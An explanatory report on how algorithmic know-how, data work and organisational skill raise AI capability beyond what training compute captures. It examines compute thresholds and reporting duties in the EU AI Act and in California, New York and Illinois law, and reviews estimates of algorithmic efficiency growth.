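# Frontier AI Capability from Know-How, Data and Organisation: How to Measure It and What Compute-Based Oversight Misses

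## Background: what training compute is, and what else makes a model capable

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train an AI model. Engineers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are mostly additions and multiplications. Since 2023 lawmakers have used this number to decide which models need regulatory attention. They set a compute threshold, and a developer whose model passes it takes on duties such as notifying the authorities or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. But two developers can use the same amount of training compute and produce models of quite different ability, because one of them had better methods, better data or a more skilled team.

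### How developers train a model, and how to count the work

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and training is the process of adjusting them. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer splits a vast body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs it through the model. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

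Researchers track progress with the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is the average over many tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.1 (the natural logarithm of 8), and is as uncertain as someone guessing the roll of an eight-sided die. If the probability rises to one in four, the loss falls to about 1.4. Some papers call it log-perplexity.

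A rule of thumb gives the training compute of a pretraining run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the arithmetic. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as a token passes through the model, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about four operations more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

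6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that a single Nvidia A100 chip, at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. The model above would therefore need about 190,000 chip-weeks, or 20,000 chips for nine to ten weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. At the paper's assumed rental price, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million, so this run would cost about $25 million, excluding staff and any computing outside the run.

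The formula has only two inputs, and neither reflects the quality of the data, the training method or the people in charge. Fifteen trillion tokens of carefully filtered text give the same answer as fifteen trillion tokens of duplicated web pages.

Post-training is everything the developer does to the model after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives it tasks and rewards good results, as judged by people or, in mathematics and programming, by an automatic check. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pretraining compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. They recommended that regulators count pretraining compute alone, partly because fine-tuning added so little and developers, who fine-tune the same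 model repeatedly, would have to re-measure each time. But they also reported that post-training could raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

That advice is now outdated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements used to come largely from bigger pretraining runs, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing while the model is in use. It describes post-training as needing only a moderate amount of compute but a great deal of labour.

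### Why regulators chose compute

The argument for basing oversight on compute starts with the fact that nobody trains a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, without a great deal of compute. If the design and training method stay the same, a developer who cuts compute to stay below a threshold gets a weaker model. A legal threshold based on benchmark scores would be easier to evade, because a developer could train a model to do worse on the test while leaving its other abilities largely unchanged.

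Compute is also easy to count. Developers plan large runs in detail because so much money is at stake, so they can estimate the total before training starts, while there is still time to add precautions such as stronger security. Outsiders can check the figure afterwards. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article by Pistillo and colleagues, points out that cloud companies already bill their customers by the chip-hour. Their records could confirm the total without revealing the model's design or its data. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also exempts universities and start-ups. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million in 2024, though more developers will cross any fixed threshold as chips get cheaper.

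The other inputs look much worse on these practical points. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rates compute, data, algorithms and talent on how easily outsiders can detect them, how easily their holders can stop others from using them, how easy they are to measure, and how few suppliers control them. Compute gets the top mark on all four, and no other input gets it on any. Algorithms do badly on detection and exclusion, data is just as hard to detect, and talent is the hardest to measure. These ratings are the authors' judgements rather than measurements.

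None of this shows that compute measures danger, and defenders of compute thresholds do not claim that it does. Heim and Koessler call compute an "imperfect proxy for risk" and want thresholds to serve as an "initial filter". They think a threshold should bring a model to the regulator's notice and make the company work to understand the risks, and that the safeguards required should then depend on tests of what the model can do. Pistillo and colleagues likewise treat a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and want a mechanism for updating it.

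The caution is needed because training compute is connected to risk through three loose links. More compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with higher capability, and higher capability with greater risk. The first link is the firmest, as loss has fallen regularly with compute across many models, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. The second is less regular. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and the scores jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a near miss. The third link depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

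Heim and Koessler concede that better algorithms reduce the compute a given capability requires, but they class this as natural progress, not circumvention. The distinction matters if the worry is cheating, but it matters less to a regulator who wants to know which models are dangerous, because better algorithms can put a dangerous model below the compute threshold even when nobody is trying to evade it.

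### What the count leaves out

Critics have made this point since thresholds first appeared. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper, argues that cleaner data, work on the model after pretraining and new designs can all raise capability without more training compute. Cohere builds language models, so it has a stake in how regulators treat them. The paper cites good evidence from several studies that removing duplicate or low-value text improves a model without using more compute. Its comparison of Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, to Falcon 180B, a weaker model with 180 billion, is less convincing. Parameters are only one of the two inputs to training compute, and a small model can make up much of the difference in compute by training on far more text. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against judging models by their size than against judging them by compute.

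The ingredients not counted as training compute fall into three groups. Algorithmic know-how covers the design of the model and the methods for training it, before and after pretraining. Data work means collecting, filtering and de-duplicating text, and producing new training material where none exists. Tacit and organisational skill includes the judgement of experienced researchers, much of which they have never written down, and a company's ability to coordinate many such people on one very large training run. These groups overlap. For example, a filter for web text is both an algorithm and a piece of data work, and a good one probably depends partly on the judgement of whoever built it.

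Developers' worries about theft suggest that they value these things highly. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (CFR, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He was asking for government help against industrial espionage, and did not explain how he arrived at the figure. Outsiders can rarely check such statements, because most leading developers publish little about how they build their models.

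### Intangible capital and why it is hard to see

Economists call assets of this sort intangible capital. The term covers lasting productive assets without physical form, such as software, data, research results and ways of organising work. They count as capital because someone gives up something now, such as a year of researchers' time, to produce more later.

*The Economics of Intangible Capital* (Crouzet, Eberly and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that an intangible asset has to be stored in something. An algorithm is stored in code, and a management process in a manual or in the heads of a team. The owner can therefore use the asset in many places at once, as when a company applies one training method to every model it makes. But the owner also has trouble stopping others from using it, because anyone who copies the code or learns the method has it too.

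In March 2026, for example, Anthropic accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code (Nolan, 2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the cause was a debugging file included in a routine software update, and competitors saw features the company had not yet released. Anthropic still had all the code afterwards. A company could not accidentally release 20,000 chips this way, and if they were stolen, it would no longer have them. The episode is evidence of how easily assets like code can spread, but because the leaked code belonged to a tool that works with a model, it is not evidence of how much a training secret would be worth to a rival.

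Skill stored in people is harder to copy but easier to lose. A team cannot work in two places at once, and it loses part of what it knows when it tries to explain its work to another team. If key people resign, their knowledge may leave with them, and a rival can acquire it by hiring them. Crouzet and colleagues describe how writing know-how down lets the whole firm use it but also makes it easier to imitate. A company may therefore have good reason to leave some of its most valuable methods unwritten, and a regulator who asks for documents will not find those methods.

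Intangible capital also leaves little physical trace. A large data centre can cover several football fields and needs heavy power and cooling, so analysts can usually find it on satellite images. A better training method doesn't show up on those images, because it produces a better model in the same building with the same power. Governments have also had little success in controlling ideas directly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites the failed American attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

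Company accounts do not show how much a developer has invested in know-how. A developer that buys chips records them as an asset that loses value over several years, but if it pays researchers to spend those years finding a better training method, it mostly records their salaries as a cost in the year it pays them. Crouzet and colleagues note that firms typically treat intangible investment this way, and that some of it never appears as spending, because employees contribute effort in the hope that their stake in the firm will grow.

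### Two questions that are easy to confuse

The intangible share of a developer's lead is a different quantity from the capability that a compute rule fails to catch. Know-how could therefore matter a great deal in AI without compute rules missing a great deal.

Suppose two companies each train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and one of them has secret methods with a compute multiplier of 3, meaning that they cut the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 3. The other company would need 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to catch up. The leader's whole advantage is intangible, but a rule with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP still covers both models.

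Now suppose the secret gets out and everyone adopts it. No one has an intangible advantage any more, but a small developer who once needed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some worrying ability now needs only about 7 × 10²⁴. That is under the threshold, so the rule no longer covers a model that this developer trains to have that ability.

Both processes happen at once in the AI industry. In the conversation that CFR published, Amodei estimated that better algorithms cut the cost of a given level of capability about fourfold a year, while spending on models grew about tenfold. If training compute for a fixed capability fell at that fourfold rate, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 6 × 10²⁴ two years later. The richest developers would meanwhile be far above any fixed threshold, because more chips still produce a better model at every stage. Amodei used this to defend export controls on chips.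 That argument is about who leads, and it does not reduce concern about the older capability, which many more people can afford by then.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Because it needs a stronger model to learn from, it cannot directly push the frontier forward, but it can spread existing frontier capabilities with very few resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones.

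The two questions also need different evidence. To explain a lead, one compares developers at the same moment and estimates how much of the gap would remain if they all had the same chips. Someone setting a threshold can largely ignore who is ahead, but needs to know the least training compute anyone would need to produce the ability of concern with methods and models already within reach.

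## What the existing compute rules count and require

As of December 2026, four laws use training compute to decide which AI developers have extra duties: the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The EU's main threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and the states' is 10²⁶ FLOP. Under all four laws, developers calculate their own training compute.

The American figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. No model on the market had crossed it at that time, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. A more recent federal order set up a voluntary scheme that has no compute figure and, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, leaves the matter to the director of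 the National Security Agency.

### The EU AI Act

The Act puts some duties on every "general-purpose" model and heavier ones on models with "systemic risk". Compute helps to define both groups. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The consultation draft had proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because its examples of smaller models all came from academic or non-profit researchers, whom it did not think the Act should cover.

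A model's capabilities can override the 10²³ FLOP threshold in either direction. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. Exceptionally, a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it handles a wide range of tasks well.

The upper tier works similarly. A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them, but the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) can try to rebut this by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, whatever its training compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert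 from a panel of independent scientists.

Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the dataset
- the training compute, or related figures such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
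- its reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end-users

This list does cover some capability that comes from know-how. Good data counts directly, and good training methods count if they improve benchmark results. The list does not include the team's skill.

But under Article 51(1), the Commission can designate a model only if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. That description fits a model that rivals the frontier on a tenth of the compute, but it fits poorly when a model uses little compute to reach an ability the frontier passed two years ago, even if that ability is still dangerous. Such a model could still qualify on impact if it had spread widely enough.

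The Commission also has to find out that such a model exists. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, but they hand it over only on request. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from keeping this documentation under certain conditions.

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without asking the European Parliament for a new law. Article 51(3) gives it this power and mentions both algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to use it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it. The current complaint is mostly that too many models will cross it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably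 do so within months, that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in October, when Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, set out the current definitions.

### How the EU counts operations

Researchers' published figures for training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that the EU AI Act counts the compute used for every activity meant to improve the model before deployment, and gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Reinforcement learning is not listed, but it plainly fits the description.

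Synthetic data is training material that another model writes, and producing it can take a lot of computing. Each parameter does about two operations for every token a model generates. If a model with 400 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens of training text, the cost is:

2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is most of the way to the EU's line before pretraining has begun.

A provider can estimate its total compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, their rated speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. It can also estimate the total from the model's architecture, using arithmetic such as the six-operations rule for pretraining.

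When a company distils or quantises a larger model (quantising means storing the parameters less precisely), the larger model's training compute is added to the new model's own, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A company therefore can't stay below the compute threshold by releasing only a small copy of its large model. The rule is much harder to apply when a company trains on a rival's outputs, because such a company will rarely know how much compute the rival used.

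The guidelines are looser about modified models. Whatever the original provider does after the main pretraining run remains part of the same model, as Orrick explains. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that a modifier that cannot know or estimate the original figure can use a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

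Suppose a company downloads a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and improves it with 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning. It would have to use twenty times as much compute to reach the one-third mark. On Heim and Koessler's estimate, ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than that, so few modifiers would reach it. The Commission could still argue that the improved model had changed significantly, since the one-third figure is only an indicator and the guidelines are not binding. But a skilled team that builds on someone else's model will normally have no reason to think it has any obligations under this part of the Act.

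### One definition in three states

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers any "frontier model", defined as a broadly trained, adaptable model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material ...". New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this definition almost word for word. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as apparently coordinated.

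All three legislatures thus went against Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining. Reinforcement learning uses much of its computing to generate the model's own attempts at tasks, and the phrase "computing for" seems broad enough to include that computing.

The state definition does not mention synthetic data. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining, 1.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 8 × 10²⁴ to generate training text, the total under the EU's convention is 1.03 × 10²⁶. On a plain reading of the state laws, the total is 9.5 × 10²⁵, which is below their threshold. A regulator might read "the original training run" more broadly, but a developer deciding whether to register can rely only on the text.

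Distilled models are a clearer omission. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered them and also set a floor of $100 million in computing costs. The legislature replaced both provisions with California's wording in March 2026, according to the Center for Data Innovation. A small model that learned from a frontier model now counts in New York and California only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

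Companies that fine-tune other people's models also seem to fall outside the rules. In California and New York, a "frontier developer" is someone who has trained or started to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, the threshold computing power of 10²⁶ operations on it. A company that downloads such a model and adds a little training has not used that much itself. The Illinois definition is shorter and a little less clear, but its natural reading is the same.

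The heaviest duties also depend on revenue, and apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York originally used a compute-based test for this category, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The revenue test spares start-ups, but it is a poor guide to what a developer can build. A company with rich investors and no product could pay for a frontier model and owe only the basic duties. In New York and Illinois, it would not face civil penalties for neglecting those duties, because both laws reserve the penalties for large frontier developers.

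Only California's law applies fully now. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to register from 1 January 2027 but gives them until January 2028 to publish a safety framework and begin yearly audits.

None of the three states lets its regulator impose duties on a model below 10²⁶ operations. California and Illinois encourage, but do not require, developers to report serious incidents with smaller models. The California legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed". The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It can recommend a new threshold to the legislature but cannot adopt one. New York and Illinois also ask their agencies for recommendations,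 with the first due in 2028 and 2029.

### What developers must report

The duties differ in who receives the information and how much of it concerns know-how. The inventory below marks anything about algorithms, data work, staff or the developer's internal use of its models.

| Duty | Where it applies | Who receives the information | What it reveals about know-how, staff or internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
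| Notification, with compute estimate and method of calculation | EU, systemic risk | Commission | Nothing beyond the compute total |
| Technical documentation | EU, most general-purpose models | AI Office and national authorities, on request | **Algorithms:** training methods and main design choices. **Data work:** sources, selection, cleaning and filtering |
| Information for companies that build on the model | EU, most general-purpose models | Those companies | **Data work**, in outline |
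| Summary of training content | EU, all general-purpose models | Public | **Data work**, mainly the sources |
| Copyright policy | EU, all general-purpose models | Kept by the provider | Little |
| Serious-incident reports | EU, systemic risk | AI Office | Little, unless the cause lies in training |
| Basic transparency report | Three states, all frontier developers | Public | Nothing |
| Summaries of risk assessments | Three states, large developers | Public | Capability, without its causes |
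| Safety framework | Three states, large developers | Public | **Staff:** how the company governs safety. **Internal use:** how it manages the risks |
| Summary of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Three states, large developers | State agency, in confidence | **Internal use** |
| Critical safety incidents | Three states, all frontier developers | State agency | **Internal use**, if the incident involved it |
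| Statement of owners and contacts | New York and Illinois, large developers | State agency | No research staff |
| Outside audit, every year | Illinois, large developers | Auditor; public and state in redacted form | **Staff:** senior people responsible for compliance |

Of these systems, only the EU's requires developers to report their training-compute figure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the 10²⁵ threshold, or of expecting the model to meet it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notification must include the estimate and the method behind it. The American transparency report must include the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, and the developer's website and contact details, but not the compute used in training. New York and Illinois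 will each publish a list of registered large developers, so outsiders will know that a company has crossed 10²⁶ but not by how much. A company that decides it is just under the threshold files nothing, so the state has no figure to check.

The EU's technical documentation is the only item in the inventory that would show a regulator how a developer got its results. Annex XI of the Act asks for the architecture and number of parameters, the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and where the data came from and how the provider filtered it. An official with that file could begin to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more compute. But regulators get the file only on request, it leaves out tacit skill, and its usefulness depends on how much detail the provider includes.

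The public summary of training content is much less detailed. The Commission issued a template for it on 24 July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*. Under the Act, the summary should be broad in scope rather than technical, partly to protect trade secrets. It can show that a developer used web pages, licensed books or synthetic text, but it reveals little about the filtering that makes one dataset better than another.

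The three states require more than the EU does on internal use. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. The states require large developers to send regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Of all the rules, this requirement comes closest to showing what happens inside a laboratory between releases. But the summaries are about risk, so a developer could comply fully without disclosing how many of its researchers work with an unreleased model or how much faster they have become.

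Illinois goes furthest in checking what developers say. From 2028, an independent auditor will examine every large developer each year, with access to unredacted documents and any other material it reasonably needs. The audit report must assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority to carry them out. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement but later dropped it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). But the Illinois auditor's task is to judge whether the company has complied with the law's safety requirements, not to find out why its models are good.

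In all three states, a developer may redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets in the documents it publishes, as long as it explains the redactions in general terms and keeps the full version for five years. This is reasonable for a safety framework, but it means the most valuable methods would stay out of public view even if a state added a question about them.

Employees are another possible source of information. Illinois forbids developers to punish employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, but only if those employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Illinois law doesn't cover a researcher who knows why a training run went unusually well but has no safety role. California has its own protections.

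How much California will learn in practice is still unclear. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published a year after SB 53 passed, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state gets some ways to check it. The report treats basic design choices as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also calls for stronger outside evaluation and for a response to AI systems that fully automate AI research. If AI systems did that, much of a developer's new know-how would come from models it had not released, and the only regular report on those models would be the internal-use summary.

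### The four laws side by side

| Law | Trigger | Operations that count | What developers report | Route to a model below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest; about 10²³ for basic duties | All computing meant to improve the model before deployment: pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data; for a distilled or quantised model, the larger model's total too | Compute estimate, technical documentation on request, summary of training content, serious incidents | The Commission can designate a model under Annex XIII |
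| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications; no mention of synthetic data or distillation | Transparency report and incidents within 15 days; large developers add a framework, risk assessments and internal-use summaries | None; incident reports are voluntary |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; large developers also file a statement of owners and contacts. The state can add reporting duties | None |
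| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (main duties phased in from January 2027 to January 2028) | Same as California | Same as California | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit of large developers | None; incident reports are voluntary |

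## Estimating how much progress did not come from more compute

Economists had a similar problem long before AI. An economy's output grows partly because it has more workers and machines, and partly because it uses them better. Nobody can observe the second part directly, so economists estimate how much growth the extra workers and machines should have produced and subtract it from the growth that occurred. The remainder is growth in total factor productivity, also called the Solow residual after the economist Robert Solow. It includes the effects of new technology and better management, but also errors in the statistics and anything else nobody measured.

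*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress in AI by taking the rise in capability and subtracting the part that extra training compute explains.

### Splitting the growth

The accounting starts from one equation:

effective compute (E) = training compute (C) × compute efficiency (A)

A equals 1 in the base year. If a later developer needs only a third of the compute to reach the same performance, A is 3, and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

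Because C and A multiply, the easiest way to divide the growth between them is to count doublings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute, for the models that use the most, at about 5 times a year, which is 2.3 doublings. Suppose efficiency triples each year, which is 1.6 doublings. Effective compute then grows 15-fold, or 3.9 doublings, and efficiency supplies 1.6 of them, or 41%. The general formula is:

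efficiency's share = log(growth in A) ÷ [log(growth in C) + log(growth in A)]

If efficiency grows 10 times a year instead, its share is 59%. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* estimates an intermediate 6.3 times a year for efficiency and 4.5 times for compute, which makes efficiency's share 55%.

These shares are averages over several years, and the share for a single step can differ greatly from them. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to *AI software progress*, a list of work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. In this accounting, efficiency therefore contributed more than 100% of the improvement between those two models. Figures for spending are more recent than those for FLOP. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that spending on computing was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and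 threefold at OpenAI. But total spending does not show how large the biggest training run was, so it cannot be used in place of C.

A is a residual, so it includes whatever C leaves out. Better model designs, cleaner data and lessons copied from a stronger model all raise it. It also rises if someone underestimates the compute behind a new model, or if a developer has tuned that model to the test.

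### The historical estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that most later work starts from. They began with a scaling law that predicts a model's pretraining loss from its number of parameters, N, and its number of training tokens, D:

loss = floor + a/N^α + b/D^β

The floor is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow. Researchers find the constants a, b, α and β by fitting the equation to real models.

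The team then added time to this law. They replaced N with an effective number of parameters that grows by a fixed percentage each year, and did the same for D. A model from 2020 then counts as bigger than a model from 2015 with the same N. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of A. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, efficiency would double every 8 months.

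Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 language models and had enough information to use 231, dating from 2012 to 2023. All had scores on standard test texts from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection. The team tried about 90 versions of the equation and compared how well each predicted held-out results. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of 2.8 a year.

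Their 90% interval runs from 2 months (64 times a year) to 22 months (1.5 times a year). The central figure is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. The team's preferred equation gave 8.4 months (2.7 times a year) in the March 2024 preprint and 6.1 months (3.9 times a year) in the version published later that year.

If the central rate held from 2014 to 2023, methods became about 22,000 times more efficient while training compute grew about a millionfold. Efficiency would then account for 42% of the growth. But Ho and colleagues warn that their data contain no observed gain as large as 10,000 times, because nobody in 2014 trained a huge model with the methods of the day.

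They also report a much lower share for algorithms using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. On this measure, bigger models and datasets produced 60–95% of the improvement and better algorithms only 5–40%. Algorithms contributed about 7% of the improvement from an early transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2018 to GPT-3. Shapley values divide up the fall in loss between particular models, whereas the log formula divides up growth in effective compute. Legal thresholds are in FLOP, so the log formula is more useful for judging them.

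### Measuring with benchmarks

How well a model predicts Wikipedia text is a poor guide to whether it can write software or find security flaws. Benchmarks test such abilities more directly, but each is informative for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. It assumes that a model's score on any benchmark follows an S-shaped curve determined by the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and it estimates capability and difficulty from 1,324 scores across 179 models. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach.

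To get from capability to efficiency, they used a second equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute buys while the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. The team estimated k from Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes with one recipe. On average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain in efficiency was:

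e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate depends heavily on k. If adding compute improves capability only a little, something else must have produced most of the improvement, so A has to be large. The Llama 2 family gives an estimate of 4 times a year, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20. The authors could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. To allow for this, they give a range of 1 to 50 times a year.

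The choice of equation matters about as much as the choice of family. When the team estimated k from all models at once, the yearly gain fell to 2.7 times. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so this approach attributes some of the gain from better methods to compute. A plain regression on compute and release date gave a yearly gain of 20 times. The same benchmark scores can therefore produce estimates that differ seven-fold because of the statistical method alone.

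Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a human would need. In logs, their equation is plain growth accounting:

growth in task length = γ × (growth in compute + growth in efficiency)

Estimating γ from two model families gave an efficiency gain of about 3.5 times a year. One of those families, Llama 3.1, gave 20 on the other scale, so the estimate clearly also depends on how capability is measured.

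Their paper also shows that the shares are easy to misread, because developers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments use chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume that this experimental computing is the main limit on research. Under that assumption, halving the growth of compute would also halve the growth of task length, because A would slow down along with C. The formula divides up growth but does not show what caused A to grow, so even if efficiency's share is 41%, we can't conclude that 41% of the progress would have happened with a fixed stock of chips.

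### What current reviews conclude

Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written for Epoch AI in February 2026. The uncertainty ranges of the pretraining estimates together spanned efficiency gains of 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's best guess, counting post-training as well, was about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. If compute grows 5 times a year, those limits put efficiency's share of progress between 30% and 71%. The rate is therefore very uncertain, but neither compute nor efficiency is likely to be a minor contributor.

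Ho defends the figure of 10 times a year only weakly. At that rate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their designs don't look different enough for that. Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better data and some from a few methods whose benefit grows with scale, an effect that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found in experiments. From narrower comparisons, Ho estimates a lower rate of 2 to 5 times a year. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

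Some of the statistical work, including Ho's, also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false. Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the estimated rate by as much as a factor of nine, or raise it.

Estimates in papers from later in 2026 still differ. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, or growth of 6.3 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates and uses a baseline near 3. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites yearly growth of 4 times in compute and 6 times in efficiency, which multiply to 24, but uses a deliberately cautious 10 for effective compute.

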